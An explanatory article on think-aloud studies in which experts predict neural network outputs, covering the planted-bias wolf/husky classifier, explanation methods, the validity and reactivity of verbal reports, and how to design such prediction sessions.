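# Expert think-aloud studies of how people predict neural network behaviour

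## What does it mean for an expert to predict a neural network aloud?

In a think-aloud prediction study, a person predicts what a neural network will output for a given input and voices their thoughts as they come, without being asked to explain or justify them. The recorded and transcribed speech is called a verbal protocol. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks reach their outputs, use these sessions to find out whether a person can predict a network's outputs and what they base their predictions on.

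A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Many of the networks in this literature are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and give it one label from a fixed list. This label is the network's output, and it is an error if it differs from the true label. The rule for choosing a label comes from training, not from a programmer, and it may be quite different from the one the developers had in mind.

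### The wolf, the husky and the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from Google's Inception, an existing image network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The snow is a planted bias, a misleading cue that researchers build into training data to measure how much a model relies on it.

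Someone looking at one of these photographs can make three judgements about the classifier. Output prediction, also called forward simulation, means predicting the classifier's label before seeing it. A correctness judgement means saying whether the label matches the real animal. A bias-reliance judgement means saying whether the label depends on a feature the classifier should not use.

| Photograph | Output | Is the output correct? | Does it depend on the snow cue? |
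|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Yes | Yes |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Yes | Yes |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | No | Yes |
| Husky in snow | Wolf | No | Yes |

The classifier relies on the cue equally in every row, but only some of its labels are correct. It labels a wolf in snow correctly because of its bias, so a run of correct outputs is poor evidence that a model has no such bias.

People can also make one of these judgements well and the other badly. A person who has worked out the snow rule but can't tell a wolf from a husky will predict every output but can only guess whether it is correct. The reverse case is more awkward for researchers. Ribeiro and his co-workers showed participants ten of the classifier's outputs, eight of them correct. If they had asked for predictions instead, a person who simply named the animal each time would have matched the classifier on eight of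 the ten photographs without knowing how it worked.

People asked to predict a network's answer do fall back on the true answer. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, asked crowd workers to predict which words in a passage a network would select in reply to a question. One of their networks simply picked the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Without explanations, people gave the true answer 48% of the time and the network's answer 16% of the time, even though they saw the network's choice after every question. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed their version of the wolf and husky task to avoid this problem. The classifier was wrong on half of the examples, so naming the animal would score no better than chance.

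### Kinds of explanation

In this field, an explanation is any display meant to show why a model gave an output. The most common kind is the heatmap, which colours each part of the input according to how much it contributed to the output. Ribeiro and his co-workers used something similar, a copy of each photograph with the most influential regions picked out. Their 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Before seeing the explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students gave their reasons but did not think aloud or predict outputs. They answered the same questions about the same photographs twice, and no comparison group did so without the explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look.

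Heatmaps are limited as an aid to prediction because, as Colin and colleagues put it, they show "where" to look but not "what" is there. A bright patch over a dog's ear doesn't show whether the network responds to a pointed ear or a narrow one. This hardly matters for the snow classifier, because a patch of snow contains little else the network could be responding to.

A counterfactual explanation changes the input slightly, in a way that means something to a person, until the output flips. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example from a classifier that sorts faces into smiling and not smiling. One counterfactual flipped the label to "smiling" by making a watermark on the picture more opaque while leaving the person's expression unchanged, which suggests that the classifier had come to depend on watermarks. For the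 wolf and husky classifier, an equivalent picture would keep the husky and remove the snow. The change has to be meaningful because faint noise across the pixels can also flip a label, without helping the viewer understand the classifier.

Concept explanations estimate how strongly an idea supplied by a person, such as "snow", affects the output. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested one such method, TCAV, and a heatmap method with 200 people who had to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable. A weakness of concept explanations is that someone has to think of the right concept first.

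Other explanations list internal features, which are patterns in the network's activity. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), a single feature accounted for 26% of an image network's misclassifications. More recent work often uses sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which a second network extracts from the activity of the first. Each SAE feature ideally stands for one concept, but a person still has to decide what that concept is.

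All of these displays can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the usual term for how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the output. If a heatmap with low faithfulness highlighted the husky's muzzle, a careful reader would form a clear but mistaken idea of how the snow classifier works.

### Why prediction serves as the test

Asking people whether they understand a model is a poor way to find out, though it is the easiest. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal collected ratings of explanation quality alongside test results. The ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped people work out what the model would do when the input changed.

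Prediction gives researchers something they can mark. The reasoning behind it is that a person who has grasped a model's rule can apply it to inputs they have never seen. Colin and colleagues turned this into a formula for the usefulness of an explanation method:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for a new input $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who has studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who has studied the same examples without them. A value above 1 means the explanations helped. The formula does not use the true label. Colin and colleagues hid the explanations during the test, because a display that merely encoded the label would produce perfect scores without teaching participants anything.

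Predicting an AI's decisions accurately does not prove that a person understands it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 online participants predict the decisions of a simulated AI. They treat such prediction as a minimal requirement for understanding. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

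Prediction has a fixed place in the scheme that most of this literature uses, which comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They sort evaluations of explanations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts experts to work on a real task or a part of one, for instance doctors diagnosing patients.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that lay people can do, which makes it cheaper and opens up a larger pool of participants.
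- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It computes a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation needs.

Doshi-Velez and Kim class forward simulation as a human-grounded evaluation, in which people predict the model's output "regardless of the true output". They recommend metrics that don't involve people mainly for kinds of model that human experiments have already validated. But *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counted only 128 papers that tested their claims on people, or 0.70% of those it covered. Relying on metrics alone looks risky, since Colin and colleagues found that standard faithfulness scores were a poor guide to how much heatmaps helped people predict a model's output.

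A session in which experts predict outputs combines the participants of application-grounded evaluation with the task of human-grounded evaluation. A high score therefore means that the expert can anticipate the network on the chosen inputs. It doesn't measure whether the expert would do their own job better with access to the network.

### Whose expertise, and what speech adds

An expert can be a model expert, who is skilled in machine learning or interpretability, or a domain expert, who knows the subject that the model deals with, as a radiologist knows X-rays. With the snow classifier, a model expert might suspect the background early because they have seen such shortcuts before, while a zoologist would be better at noticing that the animal labelled "wolf" is a husky. Correctness judgements rely on domain knowledge, while the other two judgements rely more on knowing how models go wrong.

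Studies have used both domain experts and machine-learning experts, though for different purposes. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) found domain experts in 46.7% of the publications it surveyed and people with machine-learning expertise in 33.3%, typically where the tool was meant for machine-learning experts. Another review, *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), describes AI experts as "almost absent" from studies that assess transparency. Participants in specialised studies do not always know the subject. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) screened 274 healthcare papers for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and excluded 84 because they had no user study and 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge for the task.

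Domain knowledge can also get in the way. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) held think-aloud sessions about a model that separates edible from poisonous mushrooms. At times the mushroom specialists stopped interpreting the explanations and talked about fungal biology instead. Some could not read the charts and hid it. Others could read them but objected that edibility depends on the species, which the charts did not help them identify. Only their spoken comments distinguish these two groups, which a score would have combined.

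Thinking aloud differs from other ways of getting people to talk about a model mostly in its timing, because people speak while doing the task. In an interview, they usually reconstruct their reasoning afterwards. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020) used both methods with the same people, who voiced their thoughts while making each decision with an AI's help and later discussed in an interview how they believed the AI reached its recommendations. A survey collects ratings or short written reasons but doesn't record how a person reached them. A usability test often includes thinking aloud, but its purpose is to find out where people struggle with an interface, whereas a prediction session is meant to find out what they believe about the network.

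Suppose an expert who has studied some of the snow classifier's outputs sees a photograph of a husky on pale sand and correctly predicts that the classifier will output "wolf". The score records only that the expert was right. A recording of the expert thinking aloud might show that they first considered the shape of the muzzle, dropped that idea after remembering that the classifier had labelled a similar dog "husky", and then settled on the light ground, though they wondered whether sand would count as snow. The researcher then learns which cue the expert used, which hypothesis they rejected and what they were unsure about, but only to the extent that the expert's words match their thinking. How closely they match is itself a research question.

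Thinking aloud can also reveal that people are answering a different question from the one the researchers care about. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) piloted an experiment with five people of diverse expertise. Participants saw a claim, some evidence, and an AI system's verdict with an explanation, and were originally asked to decide whether the claim was true. In the first three think-aloud sessions, they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then shifted the task towards evaluating the AI's output and set a time limit, and in two further sessions participants turned their attention to the system. If the researchers had looked only at the decisions, they could easily have credited the explanations with answers that came from the evidence.

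### A literature in pieces

Few studies combine experts, thinking aloud and scored predictions. The table shows what some of them did. It includes two not described so far: *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), which tested explanations on a retailer's own data and users, and *Transferable XAI* (2026), whose participants estimated neural networks' outputs for health risks or air pollution.

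| Study | Who took part | Thinking aloud | Scored output predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Should I Trust You?* (snow experiment) | 27 graduate students with machine-learning training | No | No |
| Colin and colleagues | 1,150 online participants | No | Yes |
| González and colleagues | 123 crowd workers | No | Yes |
| *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* | Users from the retailer | None reported | Yes |
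| Bobek and colleagues | 39 people: mushroom specialists and students | Yes | No |
| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (pre-test) | 5 people of diverse expertise | Yes | No |
| *Transferable XAI* (preliminary sessions) | People expected to read numbers and tables with ease | Yes | Same prediction task; formal comparison in a larger study |

*Transferable XAI* comes closest to the full combination. Its preliminary sessions had fewer trials over a longer time so that participants could talk, and a larger study then measured the effects. But its interface avoided technical and domain jargon, and the design required numeracy, which is far short of expertise in neural networks. To learn how experts predict a network, readers have to combine scores from crowd workers with what specialists said while doing other tasks, sometimes with a model that wasn't a neural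 network (the mushroom classifier used boosted decision trees). The expert groups are also often tiny, with only two or three people in some papers.

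## When do spoken thoughts reveal how someone reached a judgement?

Spoken thoughts can mislead a researcher because the words misreport the thinking, or because having to speak changes it. Veridicality is how accurately a verbal report reflects the thinking, and reactivity is a change in task performance caused by having to speak. For decades before anyone asked an expert to predict a classifier's behaviour, psychologists had studied both, mostly with students who solved puzzles, did arithmetic or read graphs. None of the experiments in this section asked people to predict a neural network's behaviour, so applying their results to prediction sessions requires some inference.

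### What people can put into words

The standard justification for think-aloud studies comes from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They treated speech as behaviour that a theory of memory has to explain, like a reaction time, and not as a direct view of the mind. On their account, whatever a person is attending to is in short-term memory, which holds only a few familiar items at once, perhaps four. People can say these items aloud as they come. Some items pass into long-term memory, where the person may or may not find them later. Information the person never attended to is in neither store, so they have to infer it if they try to report it.

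Most adults add 3 and 4 by retrieving the answer in a single step, so they have nothing to report before it. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 mentally produces intermediate results, such as 315 (7 × 45), which they can say aloud before reaching 765.

Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalization by how much mental work a person does between having a thought and saying it. The utterances in this table are invented examples of what an expert might say while predicting the snow classifier's labels.

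| Level | What the speaker does | Sample utterance | Expected effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices thoughts that are already in words | "Wolf, wolf, husky... so, wolf." | None |
| 2 | Puts images and other wordless thoughts into words | "Pale at the bottom... bit like the snowy one... wolf." | Slower, otherwise the same |
| 3 | Selects, infers or explains in order to meet a request | "Wolf, because its training photographs probably had wolves in snow, so it learned the background." | May change the course of thinking |

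Thinking aloud in the strict sense covers Levels 1 and 2, but you can't tell an utterance's level from its wording alone. An expert who was already reasoning about the training photographs could voice the last utterance with no extra work. Ericsson and Simon expected a request for reasons to do little harm if the person would have produced those reasons anyway. The request causes problems when it sends people looking for something they weren't thinking about.

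People who are really thinking aloud tend to speak in fragments. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, give examples from someone multiplying 24 by 36, including "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "let's see". An expert who speaks in tidy paragraphs that a stranger could follow has probably started explaining themselves to the researcher.

### Do people know what caused their judgement?

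Three years before Ericsson and Simon's theory, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) published a well-known attack on verbal reports, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people often can't observe what caused their own judgements, and name a plausible cause when asked. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

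Another experiment compared people's reports about themselves with outsiders' guesses. Women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Outsiders who had not read the application guessed how much each detail would influence the ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated .94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. For ratings of how likeable the applicant was, the readers' correlation was -.31, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. But they compared group averages across only five details, so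 some readers could have known what influenced them without this showing in the results.

Experts such as clinical psychologists and stockbrokers did somewhat better, and could say to some extent how heavily they had weighed different pieces of information. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these experts were reciting rules from their training, and suggested testing this by asking them for the weights before they saw any cases, or asking what weights a colleague would use. Model experts may also be reciting what they have learned. Someone who says that the snow classifier relies on the background may have worked this out from its outputs, or may just know that image classifiers often do. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking other model experts to guess what the classifier relies on without seeing any outputs.

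Ericsson and Simon accepted most of these findings but thought the researchers had asked the wrong questions, usually too late. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described, the interviewer told people they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why. The participants had never compared themselves with anyone else during the task, so they had no memory that could answer the question. Other studies asked people how they would have reacted to a different version of the experiment, or asked them to sum up their thinking over many trials. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know what they are attending to and can often describe intermediate results, which is all that thinking aloud requires. They also acknowledged that their studies did not rule out accurate reports, for instance from people interrupted in the middle of a judgement.

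The two sides read the same experiment differently. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most then thought of making a pendulum. Slightly less than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had also seen a useless hint, and all of them credited that one instead. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did report the hint, a detail others had tended to overlook. The people who left it out said the answer had come to them all at once, as it would if they had recognised it without intermediate steps.

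What people say during a task tends to match what they do next. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But this doesn't fully answer Nisbett and Wilson's objection. A shopper who thought aloud while choosing stockings might truthfully mention the weave and still choose the pair on the right because of its position. Likewise, "the ground is pale" is good evidence that an expert noticed the ground, but "I said wolf because the ground is pale" is a claim about cause. The researcher can test that claim by showing the same husky on grass and seeing whether the prediction changes.

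Unprompted remarks are better evidence of how an expert reached a judgement than agreement with a suggestion. An expert can say yes to "Did you use the snow?" without remembering how they made the prediction, and the question reveals what the researcher is looking for.

### Does speaking change performance?

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) provides the broadest evidence on reactivity. It combines 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. The effect of thinking aloud on performance was r = -.03, where zero means no difference, and it remained negligible after controlling for whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than the silent groups. All the reporting procedures tended to make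 tasks take longer.

An average near zero can hide effects that run in opposite directions. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) found a clear case of this in *The validity of verbal protocols*. Each of their 24 students did four kinds of problem. They thought aloud on one kind, worked silently on another, and on the other two worked silently and then reported their thoughts after each problem. Ericsson and Simon's theory gave reason to expect more trouble on some of these tasks than on others.

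| Task | Reason to expect reactivity | Change in proportion correct when thinking aloud | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two gambles | None | +.20 | 22% longer |
| Anagrams | None | Not significant | 44% longer |
| Adding three three-digit numbers | Heavy load on memory | -.14 | 7% longer, not significant |
| Raven's matrices (completing visual patterns) | Pictures need translating into words | Not significant | 7% longer, not significant |

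The theory allowed for longer times, so the results for the anagrams and the addition largely matched it, but those for the gambles and Raven's matrices did not. Accuracy changed on the gambles, where the theory suggested it would stay the same, and showed no significant change on the matrices, where a change was more likely. Russo and colleagues speculated that students took more care over the gambles because someone would hear their mistakes, and that talking competed with holding running totals in mind. Only six students did each combination of task and method, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The unexpected pattern is harder to dismiss, and because of it Russo and colleagues recommended adding a silent control group instead of relying on theory to rule out reactivity. In a prediction study, the control group would be experts who predict without talking.

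More recent results are also mixed. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, gave 60 psychology students six line graphs to interpret. Students who studied a graph in silence and then said what it meant were right more often than those who thought aloud throughout. Further groups thought aloud without the experimenter present or added a spoken summary at the end, and their results gave no sign that the experimenter's presence or the summary explained the difference. This is a concern for prediction studies because many explanations of neural networks are charts or heatmaps. However, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, detected no effect of thinking aloud among 99 people who answered trick questions in words. It would therefore be unwise to assume that thinking aloud leaves experts' predictions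 unchanged when they read an unfamiliar display.

### Why asking "why?" can improve a prediction

Asking people for reasons is a more predictable source of reactivity. In an experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people moved disks between pegs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Those who had to state a reason for each move found more efficient solutions and did better on a harder version afterwards. In a follow-up, people who gave their reasons silently improved as much as those who spoke, so the benefit seems to come from looking for reasons.

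Asking "Why do you think the model will say that?" can set off the same search. Suppose an expert sees a picture of a husky in snow and is about to predict "husky", having paid attention only to the animal. When asked for a reason, they might remember an earlier husky in snow that the classifier labelled "wolf" and change their prediction. The researcher has then measured how well the expert predicts when asked for reasons, which may be better than how well they predict unaided.

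Asking everyone the same question can still distort the comparison. If people predict 50% of outputs correctly without explanations and 75% with them, the utility is 1.5 on Colin and colleagues' formula. If the question adds ten percentage points to both groups' accuracy, the utility falls to about 1.42, even though the explanations are no worse. If it helps one group more, the utility could rise or fall.

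Asking for a reason can't influence a prediction that researchers have already recorded. But it can affect later predictions, because the expert now expects to be asked for a reason. Ericsson and Simon warned that people may change how they work on later trials to have the requested information ready.

Usability testers often ask such questions anyway. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, describe a relaxed style of testing in which the evaluator asks users about their feelings, opinions and reasons as they work. Studies have found that this style changes users' behaviour, but practitioners tend to think the extra information is worth it. That is reasonable when the aim is to find faults in a website, but less so in a prediction study, where the number of correct answers is itself a result.

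Even under the strict procedure, the effect of thinking aloud can depend on the setting. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people, mostly students, play a code-breaking game, sometimes interrupted by a second task. Half thought aloud, prompted only by reminders to keep talking. The effect of thinking aloud on how many codes they broke, and how quickly, depended on whether the interruptions were auditory, visual, both or absent. People who thought aloud also took longer to respond to the interruptions. Time pressure did not alter the effect of thinking aloud. In sessions with busy professionals, preventing interruptions is probably more important than avoiding a time limit.

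### When an expert has little to report

Skilled thinking is harder to report because people stop attending to steps they have practised. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program. The process typically runs about ten times faster, but its intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory. Recognising a familiar object may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves nothing to report except the result. If a zoologist looks at a husky and says only "husky", that may be a complete account of what they were aware of.

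Pressing people to explain a judgement can change it. Ericsson and Simon describe a study in which psychologists made clinical judgements from two series of patients' profiles. In the second series, some of them had to talk as they worked, and the experimenter asked questions whenever a profile seemed to need more explanation. Those who talked took two to three times as long as they had in silence. A formula fitted to their judgements in one series also predicted their judgements in the other less well than it did for psychologists who stayed silent, apparently because they had begun to weigh the information differently.

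In 1998, Ericsson and Simon cited studies in which experts thinking aloud voiced planning, evaluation and reasoning that contributed to their superior performance. Much of this work follows a method from chess research, in which strong players choose the best move in an unfamiliar position. The players can report the alternatives they weigh, but they often leave out what first made a good move stand out.

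Predicting a classifier's output probably involves both recognition and slower reasoning. Someone who knows dogs can name the animal in a photograph by recognition. Working out what the snow classifier will call it takes longer and gives the expert more to talk about, because they have to remember earlier outputs and decide which cue matters. An expert may therefore talk a good deal about what the label will be but say little about whether it is correct. A model expert who has seen hundreds of similar heatmaps might skip even the reasoning about the label and, on seeing the display, immediately say "it's using the background".

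Silence is therefore weak evidence that no reasoning took place, which complicates the other main result from Byrd and colleagues. One of their questions asked what place a runner is in after passing the person in second, and the tempting wrong answer is "first". When people thought aloud, about a fifth of the correct answers came with no sign of reflection, while more than a quarter of the tempting wrong answers did show it. Researchers could not have detected the reflection behind those wrong answers from the answers alone. The correct answers without signs of reflection are harder to interpret, because some people may have reconsidered without saying so.

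### Speaking during the task or afterwards

When people think aloud, they give a concurrent report, describing their thoughts as they work. In a retrospective report, they describe their thoughts after the task, so they don't have to talk while working on a difficult problem, but they have to rely on memory. Russo and colleagues compared the two kinds of report, looking for errors of omission, where people leave out thoughts they had, and errors of commission, where they report thoughts they did not have.

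Omissions were most obvious when students reported their thoughts afterwards with only their own answer in front of them. They made 4.6 statements per Raven's problem, compared with 17.7 when they thought aloud. On addition problems, students who saw the original problem again made 13.3 statements per problem, compared with 10.1 when thinking aloud, most likely because some of them redid the sum and reported steps from the second attempt. These comparisons can't give exact error rates because there is no perfect record of what the students originally thought, and those who thought aloud may also have left things out.

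An expert who sees a photograph again and tries to recall their prediction is in much the same position as the students with the sums. They can easily analyse the picture afresh and mistake the new analysis for a memory. Retrospective reports are safest when the judgement was short and the expert is asked immediately, while some of the thinking may still be in short-term memory, so they suit predictions that take only a second or two and are too quick to narrate. It is also better to ask "What were you thinking on that photograph?" than "How did you generally decide?" at the end of a session, since Ericsson and Simon found that general questions encourage people to theorise about themselves.

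Asking people to report their thoughts only after they make a prediction may still affect the prediction. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, students' accuracy sometimes changed even when they worked silently and reported later, perhaps because they knew they would have to report.

A final interview is better suited to asking what an expert now believes about the network. For example, the researcher can ask, "Which cue do you think the classifier uses?" and check the expert's theory against the classifier. The expert can answer without remembering how they reached a prediction half an hour earlier.

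## How is a prediction session with experts set up?

There is no standard protocol for sessions in which experts predict a neural network's outputs aloud. Researchers can piece one together from prediction experiments, which mostly used lay people working silently, and from think-aloud studies of data scientists, who were usually doing something other than predicting. For the snow classifier, a session might run like this:

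| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | The researcher finds out what each expert knows about machine learning and about dogs |
| Lesson | The expert learns to read heatmaps, with examples from a different classifier |
| Warm-up | The expert thinks aloud during an unrelated task, such as mental arithmetic |
| Practice | The expert predicts labels for some photographs and sees the classifier's label after each one |
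| Test | The expert thinks aloud while predicting labels for new photographs, and the researcher keeps the classifier's labels hidden |
| Interview | The researcher asks what the expert now believes about the classifier |

### Who counts as an expert?

Test scores, self-ratings and work experience can give different answers about who counts as an expert. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who thought aloud while exploring a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model used boosted decision trees, so it was not a neural network. Participants had plots from SHAP, a popular tool that scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. They then answered ten scored multiple-choice questions, still thinking aloud. Some questions asked how a small change to the input would affect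 the model's prediction, which is close to output prediction.

In the first round of recruitment, the researchers advertised on Reddit and LinkedIn and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In the interviews, most of these people knew less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the session. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and trusted contacts. They also dropped a self-rating questionnaire because almost everyone had rated themselves highly.

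In the second round, the researchers classed anyone who scored 67% or more on the test as an expert, but they could overrule the score after hearing people describe their work. They say they rarely did so, yet in their list of participants, seven of the 11 novices scored above the cut-off and one expert scored 45%. One novice had the same score as the top expert. Half of the experts had 15 months or less of job experience. The expert and novice labels therefore seem to reflect the researchers' impression of each person more than the test score.

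The novices answered 81% of the questions correctly and the experts 74%, but the groups were so small that the gap could easily be chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to working style, because the novices studied every plot closely while the experts skimmed them and often preferred to run their own code. If an expert in a prediction session distrusts a display and ignores it, their score is weak evidence of whether the display was informative.

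An older study, *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), found a clearer benefit from experience. It observed 11 data scientists at a technology company, then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, who gave written answers to scored questions about similar plots. Neither part used a neural network or scored predictions of a model's output. In the survey, more experienced people read the plots more accurately. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable, although these correlations were weak (-.17 and -.27). Both studies found more caution among experienced people, but only the larger one found more accuracy.

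Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, studied domain knowledge by giving the same people familiar and unfamiliar material. Their 96 online participants, all native English speakers, judged whether a neural network had read handwritten digits correctly. Some digits were Arabic numerals and others came from Kannada, an Indian script. Participants saw the network's output, with three similar examples as an explanation, so they were judging its answers rather than predicting them. They did not think aloud. Excluding neutral ratings, they recognised 77% of the network's errors on Arabic numerals but only 43% on Kannada ones. Differences between people can't explain the gap, because everyone judged both scripts. However, being able to read numerals is a modest form of expertise compared with a radiologist's.

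Describing each participant's experience with models, the particular kind of explanation and the subject matter is more informative than calling them all experts. One person can also be more than one kind of expert. Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), including a medical doctor who worked mainly as a data scientist. That person might count as both a model expert and a domain expert in a study of X-rays, but only as a model expert in a study of huskies.

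### Teaching, warming up and practising

Experts need to learn how to read an explanation without seeing the test material. Naqvi and colleagues taught SHAP with plots of income data, so that nobody saw the Titanic plots before the test.

A tutorial alone does not ensure that experts can read the display. Kaur and colleagues gave their 11 data scientists a printed tutorial. On average, the data scientists rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7, but noticed only 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared. The survey respondents also had a tutorial, but only 5.6% of them could accurately say what the score axis meant on a plot explaining a single prediction. If an expert misreads the display, a wrong prediction may not reflect the quality of the explanation.

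A short comprehension test can catch misunderstandings. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal tested whether participants understood the explanations and the procedure, and screened out two people with low scores. Their participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and were easier to replace than specialists. With experts, it may be better to repeat the lesson and record who needed it.

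The warm-up lets people practise talking without explaining themselves. It should have nothing to do with the classifier, because otherwise it gives them extra training on it. The script that Naqvi and colleagues published has no warm-up between the instructions and the task, and their researchers then nudged people to voice their "thinking, reasoning, and decision-making processes". Asking people for their reasoning encourages them to justify themselves, which can change their performance.

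Participants then practise with the classifier itself. The number of training examples varies a lot between studies. Colin and colleagues gave participants 5, Hase and Bansal gave 16, and Baer and colleagues gave 20. Hase and Bansal did not let participants look back at the examples while predicting, and some reported that it was hard to remember what they had learned. Thinking aloud could make this worse. Researchers can leave the practice photographs on the table so that the score doesn't depend on memory, which they rarely want to measure.

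More practice does not guarantee better predictions. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could alter examples during training and watch how the model's output and the explanation changed. They still predicted outputs on new examples only slightly better than chance, and the explanations made no difference. If experts did no better, a researcher couldn't tell whether the explanations had failed or the task was too hard for anyone, so it is worth checking beforehand that some people can learn to predict the model.

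### Getting people to judge the model

In the pre-test in Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the main difficulty was that participants judged the claims rather than the AI. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) published the same study as a separate paper, *Show me the evidence*.

The five participants had backgrounds in physics, international relations, computer science, translation and sustainability, so they were not a group of model experts. Each session lasted about an hour. Participants thought aloud about six claims. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict, its certainty and the evidence it had used, so they did not have to predict an output. Two claims came with an explanation of the verdict, two with an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and two with no real explanation.

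People could answer the original question, whether each claim was true or false, from the evidence alone. After three sessions, the researchers replaced it with a choice between "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research" and limited participants to five minutes per claim. In two more sessions, the new participants paid more attention to the AI. But the researchers made both changes at once and tested them on only two people, so it is unclear which change helped, or whether these two would have paid more attention anyway.

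The recordings also exposed problems with the material. The researchers replaced claims that participants found too vague, too familiar or too hard to understand. Participants kept asking where the evidence came from, so they were told to treat all of it as reasonably reliable.

People relied less on the evidence in the revised task, but they still used it. In the main experiment, 208 crowd workers did this task without thinking aloud. They reported relying on the evidence in 68% of their decisions and on the AI's explanation in 52%. For the snow classifier, the right question would be "What will the classifier call this animal?" rather than "What is this animal?", but some experts will probably still slip into naming the animal. The questionnaire in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) is suitably explicit. It asks people with and without machine-learning experience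 whether "the model" would identify a student's actions as an attempt to game a tutoring system.

### What to ask, and in what order

On each test trial, the expert predicts the output, then judges whether it will be correct, and then says whether it depends on the suspected bias. They rate their confidence in each answer as they give it. The researcher reveals nothing until after the last trial, because seeing the classifier's label would turn the remaining trials into more practice and could change how confident people remember being.

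Explanations can also reveal the output. LIME, the method from the original snow experiment, normally includes a predicted probability, which nearly reveals the label. Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. They also tried a variant called counterfactual simulation, in which people saw an input and its output, then predicted the output for an edited version. For example, an expert might see that the classifier labelled a husky in snow "wolf", then predict its label for the same husky on grass.

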